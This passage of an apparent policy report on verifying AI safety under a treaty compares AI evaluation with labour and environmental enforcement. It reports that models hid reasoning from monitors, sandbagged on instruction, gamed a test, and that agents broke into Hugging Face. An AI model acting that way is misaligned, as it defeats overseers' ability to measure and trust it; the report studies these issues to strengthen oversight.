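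Many of these methods depend on reading the model's written reasoning, which is becoming less reliable. When OpenAI told models to change how their reasoning was written, for example by avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases of a given length, compared with 16.1% for Sol. When told to, Astra could also underperform in evaluations without OpenAI's monitors catching it. There is no evidence that it does this without being told to. But a developer that wanted to pass a biological weapons test could tell its model to underperform, and outside testers would need enough access to find out.

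### How much outsiders can see

Each increase in access lets testers rule out more explanations for a good result, but also exposes more of the developer's secrets:

| Access | What testers can do | What they still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public service | Ask questions and repeat them | Whether a filter is hiding a dangerous ability |
| Queries with safeguards off and full reasoning visible | Look for hidden abilities and signs of awareness | Much of what the model does not write down |
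| Weights, or tools that work on them | Fine-tune the model and weaken its evaluation awareness | How the company trained the model and uses it internally |
| Training records, internal logs and staff | Look for training that rewarded deception, and for incidents | Whatever the company failed to record or withholds |

METR had roughly the second level of access to Sol. OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw reasoning, and answered a questionnaire. Apollo had even less time and data for Astra, and could see the model's reasoning on only two of its three days.

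Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the danger depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Apollo says no test of the final model could have caught that incident, which arose much earlier in development.

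Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to defend: training never rewarded the model for subverting its developers, strong tests found no tendency to do so, the model never tried it during internal use, and the developer would detect subversive reasoning. Ordinary testing addresses only the second. Checking the other three requires access to the developer's training records, internal logs and monitoring systems.

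### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators the same access that employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic started with METR in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams.

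Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of access that Anthropic gives outside evaluators. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic's staff can talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

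Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. These terms are much better than those of the Sol evaluation. A treaty body could adopt the same terms, since they protect secrets without letting the company choose the conclusion.

Anthropic's other arrangements are less independent. It says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But it will fund evaluation work by Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic compares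 its evaluators to bank examiners, who work for a regulator rather than the bank.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, which required only an independent external auditor or evaluator. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised.

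Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. This would make their work more useful for checking compliance, because a claim such as "we tested every model before our staff used it" is much easier to judge than a general claim that the company is careful. But evaluators currently have only the access that companies choose to give them, and a foreign government would have to trust a report from people the developer selected.

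### National institutes and their joint tests

A treaty body could have government institutes test models, so that developers would not choose their own testers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reported that members changed its name and mandate at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK now coordinates the network.

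The network has run three joint tests, mainly to find out whether institutes in different countries can test a model in comparable ways. In the first, in November 2024, the institutes tried common methods on Meta's Llama 3.1. The second looked at how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. This matters for a global standard because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Swahili.

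The third joint testing exercise, published in July 2025, covered AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using tools. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among its subjects. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. The British institute's published list of participants did not include the United States.

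The network met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guidance on best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose a test for a given purpose, keep settings and scoring comparable, bring out a model's abilities and record the results. A treaty body would need all of this to compare a test in London with one in Tokyo. But the guidance sets no pass mark, and the network has no power to demand access to a model or rule on compliance.

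Members are still working on questions that a legal standard would have to answer. Singapore's institute has examined how to test a whole AI system, including its tools, rather than only the model. Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible about a test's purpose and methods while withholding dangerous questions and successful attacks. France's institute recommends first identifying which results would change a decision. Testers would then start with light tests and go deeper if they found warning signs, an approach that would suit an international body with few staff.

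In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has since tested Chinese models. In 2025, it reported that, with a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

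DeepSeek had published the model's weights, so the institute did not need the company's permission to test it. But China could hardly accept the result as neutral evidence for a sanction, since the institute is part of the government of the country where DeepSeek's main competitors are based. A joint test by several countries would be more convincing, especially if the accused country's experts could watch and repeat it.

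### Testing a model without seeing its weights

Closed models are harder to test jointly because their developers will not hand the weights to a foreign institute. The testers may not want to reveal their questions either, since the developer could train the model on them. Questions about making a pathogen can also be dangerous in themselves. The simplest solution is for the developer to run the model on its own computers and let testers send it questions. This protects the weights but exposes the questions, and the testers have to trust that the answers come from the right model.

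Confidential computing or a neutral data centre could protect both sides, because only a result they had agreed on beforehand would leave the system. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping the infrastructure transparent and the test content secret, so that each side can confirm, without seeing the questions, that the software does not steal anything.

Agreeing on that result is hard. If the system had released only a score when METR tested Sol, the testers might have received 11.3 hours or 270 hours without learning that the model had cheated. METR needed to look at what the model had done, and testers need the same detail to tell whether a model recognised the test, misunderstood a question or deliberately gave a bad answer.

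Releasing full transcripts would solve much of this problem without leaking many of the weights. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 6.5 trillion bits at the usual precision. A thousand transcripts of 100,000 characters each contain about 800 million bits, so even malicious test software that filled them with stolen weights could smuggle out only about 0.01% of the model. The more realistic worry is that the transcripts would reveal how the model reasons, or contain working instructions for a weapon. A few inspectors cleared by both sides could read the transcripts inside the secure site, but each government would then have to trust the other's inspectors.

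Secure hardware also makes elicitation more difficult. Good testers change their methods after each failed attempt, but a confidential system works best with a fixed program that both sides have approved, so the developer might have to review every change and the testers could run out of time. A trial with novices would also require them to use the model over days or weeks. The secure system could protect the weights during that time, but it could not evaluate the laboratory results.

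Even perfect secrecy would not stop a model from sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. Harack and colleagues list this among the open-ended challenges in model evaluation. Testers could fine-tune the model inside the secure system to see whether a hidden ability appears, but only if the developer permitted it and the software supported it. For now, confidential testing seems most useful for fixed sets of questions with clear answers, which could help screen models for dangerous knowledge. To assess whether a model would help someone build a weapon, which is harder, testers would still need much of the access that developers are most reluctant to give.

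## How labour standards are monitored and enforced through trade

Governments have restricted trade because of how factories treated their workers, though none has yet done so because an AI model failed a safety test. They have also spent decades learning what outsiders can find out about a workplace when its owner would rather hide the facts.

### The International Labour Organization

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency founded in 1919, writes most international labour standards. Governments, employers and unions all vote at its annual conference, which has adopted more than 190 conventions on subjects such as forced labour, child labour and the right to form a union. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it.

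Countries that have ratified International Labour Organization (ILO) conventions report to the ILO on how they apply each one, normally every three years for the most important conventions. A committee of independent legal experts compares the reports with national law and with comments from unions and employers, who may contradict their government. The International Labour Conference then questions about two dozen governments in public each year. The ILO can't send inspectors into a factory uninvited, so it often depends on unions to learn what happens in practice.

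A union, an employers' association or another government that has ratified the same convention can also file a formal complaint. The most serious complaints lead to a commission of inquiry, which hears witnesses and recommends changes. If the accused government ignores the recommendations, Article 33 of the ILO's constitution lets the conference take whatever action it considers "wise and expedient" to secure compliance.

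The conference has invoked Article 33 only three times, against Myanmar in 2000, Belarus in 2023 and Myanmar in 2025. The 2000 resolution concerned forced labour, including the army's use of villagers to carry supplies and build roads. It asked ILO members to make sure that their dealings with Myanmar did not help forced labour continue, but each member decided what action to take. Sixteen governments voted against the resolution, according to *Why democracy in Myanmar demands an Article 33 Resolution* (2025), a statement by the regional union federation ITUC-Asia Pacific.

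Myanmar's government formally banned forced labour, let the ILO station an officer in the country in 2002 and accepted a complaints system in 2007, but the army went on using forced labour. The ILO began lifting its measures in 2012, after the military had handed some power to a civilian government. It's hard to tell how much the measures contributed to that change. The United States banned imports from Myanmar in 2003, but mainly because of the military's attacks on the democracy movement.

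Myanmar's military took full power again in 2021. In October 2023, an ILO inquiry reported far-reaching violations of the conventions on forced labour and freedom of association, according to Newswav's *Myanmar slams UN labour resolution*. The ILO's conference invoked Article 33 in June 2025, this time by consensus. Fortify Rights (2025), a human rights group, says the resolution urges governments, companies and unions to review investments and supply chains that may support the regime, along with supplies of weapons, jet fuel and money.

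Myanmar's labour ministry replied that the ILO resolution would have no impact on the country's businesses, according to Bernama's *Myanmar Junta Rejects UN Labour Resolution as Politically Driven* (2025). The ministry was partly right, because the resolution does not itself restrict trade. The ILO can find that a government has broken a rule, but it relies on its members to impose penalties.

### Cambodia: larger quotas for better factories

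The United States offered Cambodia a reward instead. At the time, it limited clothing imports from most developing countries by quota. Under a textile agreement in effect from 1999 to 2004, it offered to raise Cambodia's quota if working conditions in the country's clothing factories improved. The increase could reach 14% a year at first, and 18% after the two governments extended the agreement. American officials decided each year how large an increase Cambodia had earned. They refused one at the end of 1999, then granted part of it in 2000 after Cambodia agreed to let the ILO inspect the factories.

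The quota belonged to the whole country, so a factory that mistreated its workers could have benefited from improvements its competitors had paid for. To prevent this, Cambodia's commerce ministry ordered that only factories registered for inspection could use the quota or bid for more of it. According to the ILO, 190 factories had registered by November 2001.

The ILO hired and trained local people as inspectors, according to Maquila Solidarity Network's *Trade Agreements and Labour Rights*. An advisory committee of government officials, manufacturers and unions gave each side some influence over the programme. The ILO first published a report that described the problems without naming the factories. After giving managers time to fix the problems, it published a second report that named each factory and listed what it had and had not fixed.

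*Combining global and local forces* (Polaski, 2005) links the policy to better treatment of workers and more orders for the factories. Employment in the industry grew quickly. Some of that growth would probably have happened without the policy, because buyers were looking for low-cost countries with unused quota, but the inspections at least did not drive buyers away.

The American reward ended with the quota system on 1 January 2005. Inspections continued under the name Better Factories Cambodia because the Cambodian government made them a condition of an export licence. At a conference reported in the Carnegie Endowment's *Promoting Cambodia's Competitiveness in Post-MFA World* (2005), speakers hoped that foreign brands would keep buying from Cambodia partly because of its labour record. Human Rights Watch later wrote that the programme had lost clout without the trade incentive, although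 by January 2015 it covered 536 clothing factories and 12 shoe factories.

The programme also stopped naming individual factories in late 2006, which let researchers study how publicity had affected compliance. Ang, Brown, Dehejia and Robertson (2012) found that compliance kept improving after the change, but more slowly. The slowdown was greater at factories that did not sell to a well-known brand with a reputation to protect.

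In 2014, Better Factories Cambodia began naming factories again, this time on a public website that showed whether each one met 21 critical requirements. A 2020 study by Robertson found that compliance rose after publication resumed. Neither study was an experiment, and wages, labour unrest and other conditions in Cambodia also changed during those years. But the two results are consistent, and publishing a factory's name costs far less than another round of inspections.

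Workers' accounts suggest that the inspectors missed a good deal. In Human Rights Watch's *Better Factories Cambodia*, two workers describe learning one morning that the ILO would visit that afternoon. Managers reduced their workload, told them to hide materials in the stockroom and warned them not to mention long overtime. The workers also heard that the factory would lose business if they spoke up. This last threat was effective because it was partly true, since workers who report a breach may lose their jobs if the penalty is lost orders.

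### Guatemala: a breach without a penalty

The United States took a more legalistic approach in CAFTA-DR, its trade agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic. Each government promised to enforce its own labour laws, and another member could take it to arbitration if it didn't. A government that lost and still didn't comply could be fined up to about $15 million a year. No agency inspected factories under the agreement, so the accusing government had to collect its own evidence.

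Guatemalan unions and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, complained to the US Department of Labor in April 2008. The United States asked for an arbitration panel in 2011, then suspended the case while the two governments negotiated a plan to improve enforcement. The International Labor Rights Forum's *Wrong Turn for Workers' Rights* says Guatemala failed to carry out key parts of that plan. The case resumed in September 2014, an arbitrator resigned partway through, and the panel ruled in June 2017, nine years after the complaint.

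The CAFTA-DR arbitral panel accepted much of the American account in its ruling, *In the Matter of Guatemala* (2017). It found that employers at eight workplaces had illegally dismissed workers for union activity, and that Guatemala had failed to enforce court orders to take them back or compensate them. The failures affected 74 workers and in some cases lasted for years.

But the United States also had to prove that the failures formed "a sustained or recurring course of action or inaction" and that they occurred "in a manner affecting trade". The panel decided that a failure affected trade only if it gave some competitive advantage to an employer engaged in trade between the member countries. It rejected the American argument that any failure that reduced an exporter's costs would be enough, reasoning that the savings might be too small or too brief to give an advantage.

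It then examined the workplaces in turn:

- Four companies loaded and unloaded ships at the port of Quetzal. They might have saved money by dismissing union supporters, but the United States did not show that they had passed the savings on to exporters, or that loading costs were large enough to make a difference.
- A rubber plantation, Solesa, had failed to reinstate two workers. The evidence that it exported at all was one worker's unsupported statement, which did not say where the rubber went.
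- Two clothing factories, Fribo and Alianza, did export to the United States. Fribo took back 15 dismissed workers after about three months, and the evidence against Alianza covered only one worker. The panel could not tell whether either case had weakened the union.
- A third clothing factory, Avandia, had dismissed all nine members of a new union's executive committee when the union tried to start negotiations. Nine months after a court ordered their return, only two were back, in lesser jobs. The panel concluded that this must have stopped the workers from organising and given Avandia an advantage.

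The United States proved an effect on trade at one workplace out of eight. One case could not be "recurring", and the panel did not have enough evidence to call it "sustained", so it found that Guatemala had not broken the agreement. A second claim, about poor labour inspections, also failed, partly because most of the events happened after the United States requested the panel.

The panel said that it could infer an advantage from the circumstances, without company accounts or exact figures. A few statements from union organisers about what happened after the dismissals might have won the case for Fribo's workers. But such statements are dangerous to give. The United States blacked out details that could have identified witnesses, and the two governments disputed whether the panel could rely on that evidence.

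The wording did more damage than the missing statements, because the negotiators had attached an economic test to the labour enforcement rule that few dismissed workers could ever help to meet. The United States, Mexico and Canada reversed the burden of proof when they replaced their old trade agreement with the USMCA in 2020. Under the USMCA, a failure to enforce labour law counts as affecting trade unless the accused government shows otherwise (Congressional Research Service, *USMCA*, 2026).

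### Mexico: penalties for a single factory

The USMCA also created the Rapid Response Mechanism, which targets individual workplaces. It covers the rights to organise and bargain collectively in manufacturing, mining and services, but not farming. Mexico can use it against American workplaces too, but only those already under an enforced order from the US labour board, and it has never done so.

Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* (2026) describes how the mechanism handles complaints. Anyone can petition a committee of American officials, who have 30 days to decide whether the evidence is credible. If it is, the United States asks Mexico to investigate. Mexico has 10 days to agree and 45 days to finish, and its labour ministry carries out the inspection. If the ministry confirms the breach, the two governments try to agree on a remedy. If they disagree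 about the breach or the remedy, the United States can request a panel of labour experts, who may visit the site.

Economic pressure usually starts when the United States requests an investigation, because it also stops settling the final customs duty on the factory's goods, leaving importers unsure what they will owe. If a panel finds a breach, the United States can remove the factory's tariff preferences or impose penalties on its goods. It can block the goods of repeat offenders.

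An early success was at a General Motors plant in Silao with 6,500 employees. In April 2021, Mexican officials halted a workers' vote on the union contract there after finding destroyed ballots. The United States requested a review in May, and Mexico held a new vote in August with ILO observers present. Workers rejected the old contract and, the following February, elected an independent union, which negotiated an 8.5% pay rise. The union election came nine months after the American request, whereas the Guatemala case took nine years.

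By August 2026, the United States had used the mechanism about 40 times, and six cases had involved a panel, according to the Congressional Research Service. Two panels have found breaches, at the Atento call centre in 2025 and the Camino Rojo mine in 2026. The Camino Rojo panel inspected the site before ruling. Mexico won the first panel decision, in 2024, on the San Martín mine, where workers had been on strike since 2007. The panel found that it had no jurisdiction, according to ICPA's *Labor* (2026), a tracker kept by an importers' association.

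USMCA labour cases have helped workers in individual disputes, but their overall effect is small. American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins* (2025), from a group that campaigns for stronger enforcement, reports that dismissed workers got their jobs back in nearly two-thirds of concluded cases. Brookings counted 32 concluded cases by August 2025, and in 11 of them workers gained a new union or a new or revised contract. The US government estimated that 42,000 workers had benefited by January 2025, which is less than 1% of Mexico's manufacturing workforce.

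Some remedies did not last. The American Economic Liberties Project found that company statements of neutrality and training in union rights often changed little, and that most cases since 2023 had not produced a new union or contract. After two petitions at VU Manufacturas, an auto parts maker already near bankruptcy, the company closed the factory rather than bargain with an independent union.

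The mechanism can also be slow. A petition against the auto parts maker Akwel arrived in October 2024, Mexico confirmed the breach in January 2025, and the governments did not close the case until September 2026. Mexico's investigators found no breach at Corporación de Occidente, a tyre maker, but the two governments later agreed on a plan that offered twelve dismissed workers reinstatement or severance pay. This suggests that American pressure can matter as much as the formal finding.

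That pressure may sometimes serve purposes other than protecting workers' rights. When the United States opened a case against a Yokohama tyre plant in September 2026, it mentioned in its announcement that Yokohama had recently closed its factory in Virginia, with the loss of nearly 600 American jobs. Mexican unionists and their lawyers had filed the petition, and the allegations may well be true, but Mexico has reason to suspect mixed motives. According to Brookings, Mexico increasingly demands more evidence and wants the United States to use the mechanism only as a last resort.

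On 1 July 2026, the United States declined to renew the USMCA in its current form. The agreement stays in force until 2036, with a review every year unless the three countries renew it sooner. The United States has continued to use the mechanism, and by mid-October it had opened three new cases in less than a month, all against suppliers to the car industry. ICPA reports that American negotiators expect talks on labour rules to continue into 2027.

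### What private factory audits find and miss

Most factory inspections are not carried out under a treaty. Clothing and electronics brands pay audit firms to check suppliers against a code of conduct, or tell the suppliers to pay. A supplier that does badly may lose orders. An auditor typically spends a day or two on site walking through the building, reading payroll records and interviewing some workers.

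On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them workers in its five clothing factories. Private auditors had visited at least two of those factories under a code used by European retailers. The code did not require them to assess the building's structure, and auditors are rarely engineers. When cracks appeared the day before the collapse, a bank on a lower floor sent its staff home. Factory managers ordered their workers back in, and the workers had no union strong enough to help them refuse.

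More than 200 brands then signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a binding contract with unions. Engineers inspected more than 1,600 factories, the Accord published their reports, and the brands had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make repairs. This worked much better than the earlier audits, and most of the faults the engineers found have since been repaired. However, the Accord had a narrow task. It dealt with physical faults, such as weak columns and missing fire doors, which inspectors can still find on a later visit if nobody has repaired them.

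Audits can also miss hazards that they cover. The Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi received a certificate for good working conditions weeks before a fire there killed more than 250 people in September 2012. Many of the victims were trapped behind locked exits and barred windows.

Audit results depend partly on who does the audit. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before, when they had less training or experience, and when the team was all male. An earlier version of the study also found fewer reported violations when the supplier paid for the audit. When a brand compares two suppliers' scores, some of the difference may therefore come from the auditors rather than the factories.

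More audits have not always led to better scores. Richard Locke and colleagues studied Nike's monitoring of more than 800 suppliers and found that conditions at almost 80% of them had stayed the same or got worse over several years.

Auditors do best when a breach leaves physical or written evidence:

| Breach | What an auditor can check | How a factory can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Locked or blocked exits | Doors, stairs and alarms | Unlock the doors for the visit |
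| Unpaid wages or overtime | Payroll, time cards and workers' own accounts | Keep a second set of books and coach the workers |
| Barriers to union organising | Records of dismissals, and testimony from organisers | Give another reason for the dismissals; the organisers have already left |
| Forced labour | Who holds workers' passports, what they owe recruiters, whether they can leave | Leave the debt with a recruiter abroad and watch the interviews |

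Mark Anner (2012) examined about 800 audits for the Fair Labor Association, a monitoring group that many American brands belong to. The auditors recorded far more problems with safety, pay and working hours than with the right to organise. Workers could not freely unionise in most of these factories, so the low count mainly reflects how hard the breach is to see. When a factory has no union, auditors cannot see whether workers are afraid to form one or have just not tried.

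Forced labour is even harder to monitor when the state is involved. In 2020, several audit firms said they would no longer inspect workplaces in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the authorities had detained large numbers of Uyghurs and moved others into factory jobs. The auditors could not interview workers freely there, so a clean report would have been worthless. The United States responded in 2021 with a law that, rather than relying on inspection, presumes goods from the region involve forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. The USMCA's negotiators had similarly shifted the burden of proof on whether a violation affects trade.

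### Where detection worked

The more successful schemes all dealt with fixed sites. The owner of a clothing factory or a mine can't copy it to another country overnight, as someone could with an AI model. Officials in Cambodia could therefore list the factories allowed to export, and American customs officers can single out goods from one Mexican plant. Monitoring fails when a registered factory sends work to a small, unlisted subcontractor, because inspectors don't see the work done there.

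Labour enforcement also relies on testimony from workers. The Rapid Response Mechanism often begins with a petition from people inside the plant, who know about a threat or a destroyed ballot long before any official does. The case against Guatemala was weak where such testimony was missing. But workers need protection before they will speak, and reinstatement with back pay is probably the most useful kind, because it shows their colleagues that they can complain without losing their jobs.

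Repeat visits can catch some breaches that a single inspection misses. If an inspector has a 30% chance of noticing a breach on one visit, five independent visits raise the chance to 83%. The gain is much smaller if managers get advance warning each time and hide the same thing. It may also shrink if the same inspector keeps coming back, given what Short and colleagues found about familiar auditors. In the ILO's second round of reports in Cambodia, inspectors also knew what each factory had promised to fix, so a manager who had blamed a locked exit on a misplaced key would have to explain why it was still locked.

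## How environmental standards are monitored and enforced through trade

A factory that releases a banned gas leaves a trace that researchers can sometimes detect from another country, whereas an inspector can't measure a worker's fear of joining a union. But environmental regulators also have to rely on paid auditors and official tests, and companies have learned to cheat both.

### The Montreal Protocol and a banned gas

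The Montreal Protocol, which took effect in 1989, requires countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. Each country reports its production, imports and exports of these chemicals every year.

The treaty also restricts trade with countries that have not joined. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They also agreed to ban imports of listed products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from non-members. A non-member could avoid these bans if a meeting of the members found that it fully complied with the treaty's limits.

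The members considered going further and banning goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 they concluded that this was not feasible. The broadest version of the IAIO's import ban would face the same problem with goods designed with the help of an uncertified AI model.

Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the Montreal Protocol, so its original ban on trading CFCs with outsiders no longer excludes anyone. It's hard to tell how much the ban contributed to this widespread ratification. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* mentions other possible reasons for the treaty's success, including financial help from richer countries and profitable substitutes from industry.

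Countries reported that by 2010 they had stopped producing CFCs for uses that release them into the air. But in May 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of one CFC, CFC-11, in the atmosphere was falling much more slowly than it should, and that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012.

Scientists can estimate global emissions from such readings because they know roughly how fast the gas breaks down. CFC-11 lasts about 50 years in the atmosphere, so about 2% of it breaks down each year. If the atmosphere held 5 million tonnes, it would lose about 100,000 tonnes in a year, so a fall of only 40,000 tonnes would mean that about 60,000 tonnes had been newly emitted.

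*Unfinished business* reports that CFC-11 emissions rose by about 15,000 tonnes a year, or 30%, between the early and mid-2010s. Old refrigerators and foam still leak CFC-11, but these leaks should shrink as the equipment disappears. The paper concludes that only new production in breach of the Montreal Protocol could explain the increase.

The global average doesn't show where the gas came from. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used readings from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. CFC-11 levels there spiked when polluted air passed over, and the spikes grew after 2012, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. Readings from stations outside Asia were consistent with falling emissions in their regions.

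The researchers then used weather data to simulate how plumes of gas travelled to the stations. They estimated that eastern China released about 7,000 tonnes more per year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This explained 40% to 60% of the global increase. The Conversation (2019) noted gaps in the networks that detect regional emissions, so the rest could have come from places too far from any monitoring station.

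A regional estimate can't identify the factory responsible. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, sent investigators to China in 2018 and reported that foam makers were using CFC-11 illegally on a widespread basis. Chinese authorities also found and closed some illegal production sites. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, back to their level before 2013, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021).

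China had already joined the treaty, so the ban on trade with non-members did not apply to it. Members can suspend some of the trading rights of a country that does not comply, but they did not suspend China's. Publicity and Chinese enforcement seem to have been enough, although the illegal emissions continued for about five years before anyone outside the industry reported them.

### Gujarat's environmental auditors

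Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required many highly polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Auditors visit three times a year to measure pollution in wastewater and chimney gases. The plants normally choose and pay the auditors.

Many plants paid too little for a proper audit. The average price was about 24,000 rupees ($500), while the full set of measurements at a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

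Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it for two years and left the rest in the usual system. Engineering colleges rechecked some of the auditors' readings at the same places in the plants, usually within a couple of weeks.

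| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Rechecks | None that affected the auditor | A random 20% of readings, without warning |
| Pay for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors in the second year |
| Auditors' dust readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
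| Rechecked dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit for dust and other fine particles in chimney gases. Auditors in the usual system reported that 93% of plants met this limit, but 59% of the rechecked readings exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings in the usual system falsely showed compliance. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

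Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting more honest auditors. The experiment couldn't isolate the effect of each part of the reform, but reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much readings normally vary, with most of the reduction in wastewater. The exact size of the reduction is uncertain because the estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

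The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts. They probably cut more because the regulator penalized them more severely. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over 10 times the limit. Even with an honest audit, a plant slightly above the limit faced little risk of a severe penalty.

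The researchers also tested whether more government inspections would help. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), their evaluation report, gives preliminary results. Inspectors visited one group of plants 3.1 times a year on average and the other 1.4 times. The regulator cited the first group for more than twice as many violations, but costly penalties did not increase significantly, and pollution did not differ significantly between the groups.

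### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The discovery that Volkswagen was cheating began when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, tried to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could meet strict limits on nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. It hired West Virginia University to test diesel cars sold in the United States, where the limits were tighter than in Europe. The contract was worth about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

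The team found few suitable cars near the university, so it went to Los Angeles. It obtained three from two rental agencies and a private owner, according to WVU Magazine's *Double Exposure* (2016). The manufacturers therefore had no chance to prepare the cars for the test.

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted the cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on five routes covering cities, motorways and hills. California's regulator also ran the two Volkswagens through the official laboratory test on rollers. The legal limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

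| Car | Official laboratory test | Five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a nitrogen oxide trap | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen with a urea-based cleaning system | 0.016 g/km, less than half the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Third car, from another manufacturer | Not part of the laboratory tests | Within the limit, except for about 10 times the limit in the hills |

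The team drove the second Volkswagen nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. The car emitted an average of 0.26 grams per kilometre, about 16 times its laboratory result. But its emissions were within the limit when it cruised at a steady speed on flat road, so a short test on a flat motorway could have missed the problem.

The researchers ruled out some innocent explanations. They found no fault codes in the cars' computers, and they started the road tests with warm engines, which normally emit less than cold ones. However, their measurements showed a large gap without showing whether it was intentional, and they did not accuse Volkswagen of cheating. They limited their conclusions to the three cars.

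The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later explained that Volkswagen's software detected the official emissions test by tracking the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure. During the test, the wheels turn on rollers while the steering wheel stays still. When the software recognised this pattern, it turned on the full emissions controls. Some AI models can also recognise when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, but Volkswagen deliberately programmed its software to do so.

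Regulators took more than a year to get an admission from Volkswagen. The university submitted its final report in May 2014, and Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December, according to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions centre. California's regulator tested repaired cars and found their emissions were still too high. The EPA and California then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models for sale until the company explained the results.

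Volkswagen's engineers admitted the cheating to California officials on 3 September 2015. The company later said about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. The EPA's routine checks had not found a problem, partly because the agency tested only a few dozen vehicles a year. The EPA's power to keep new cars off the market helped get an explanation from Volkswagen once outsiders produced the evidence.

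### The EU's carbon border charge

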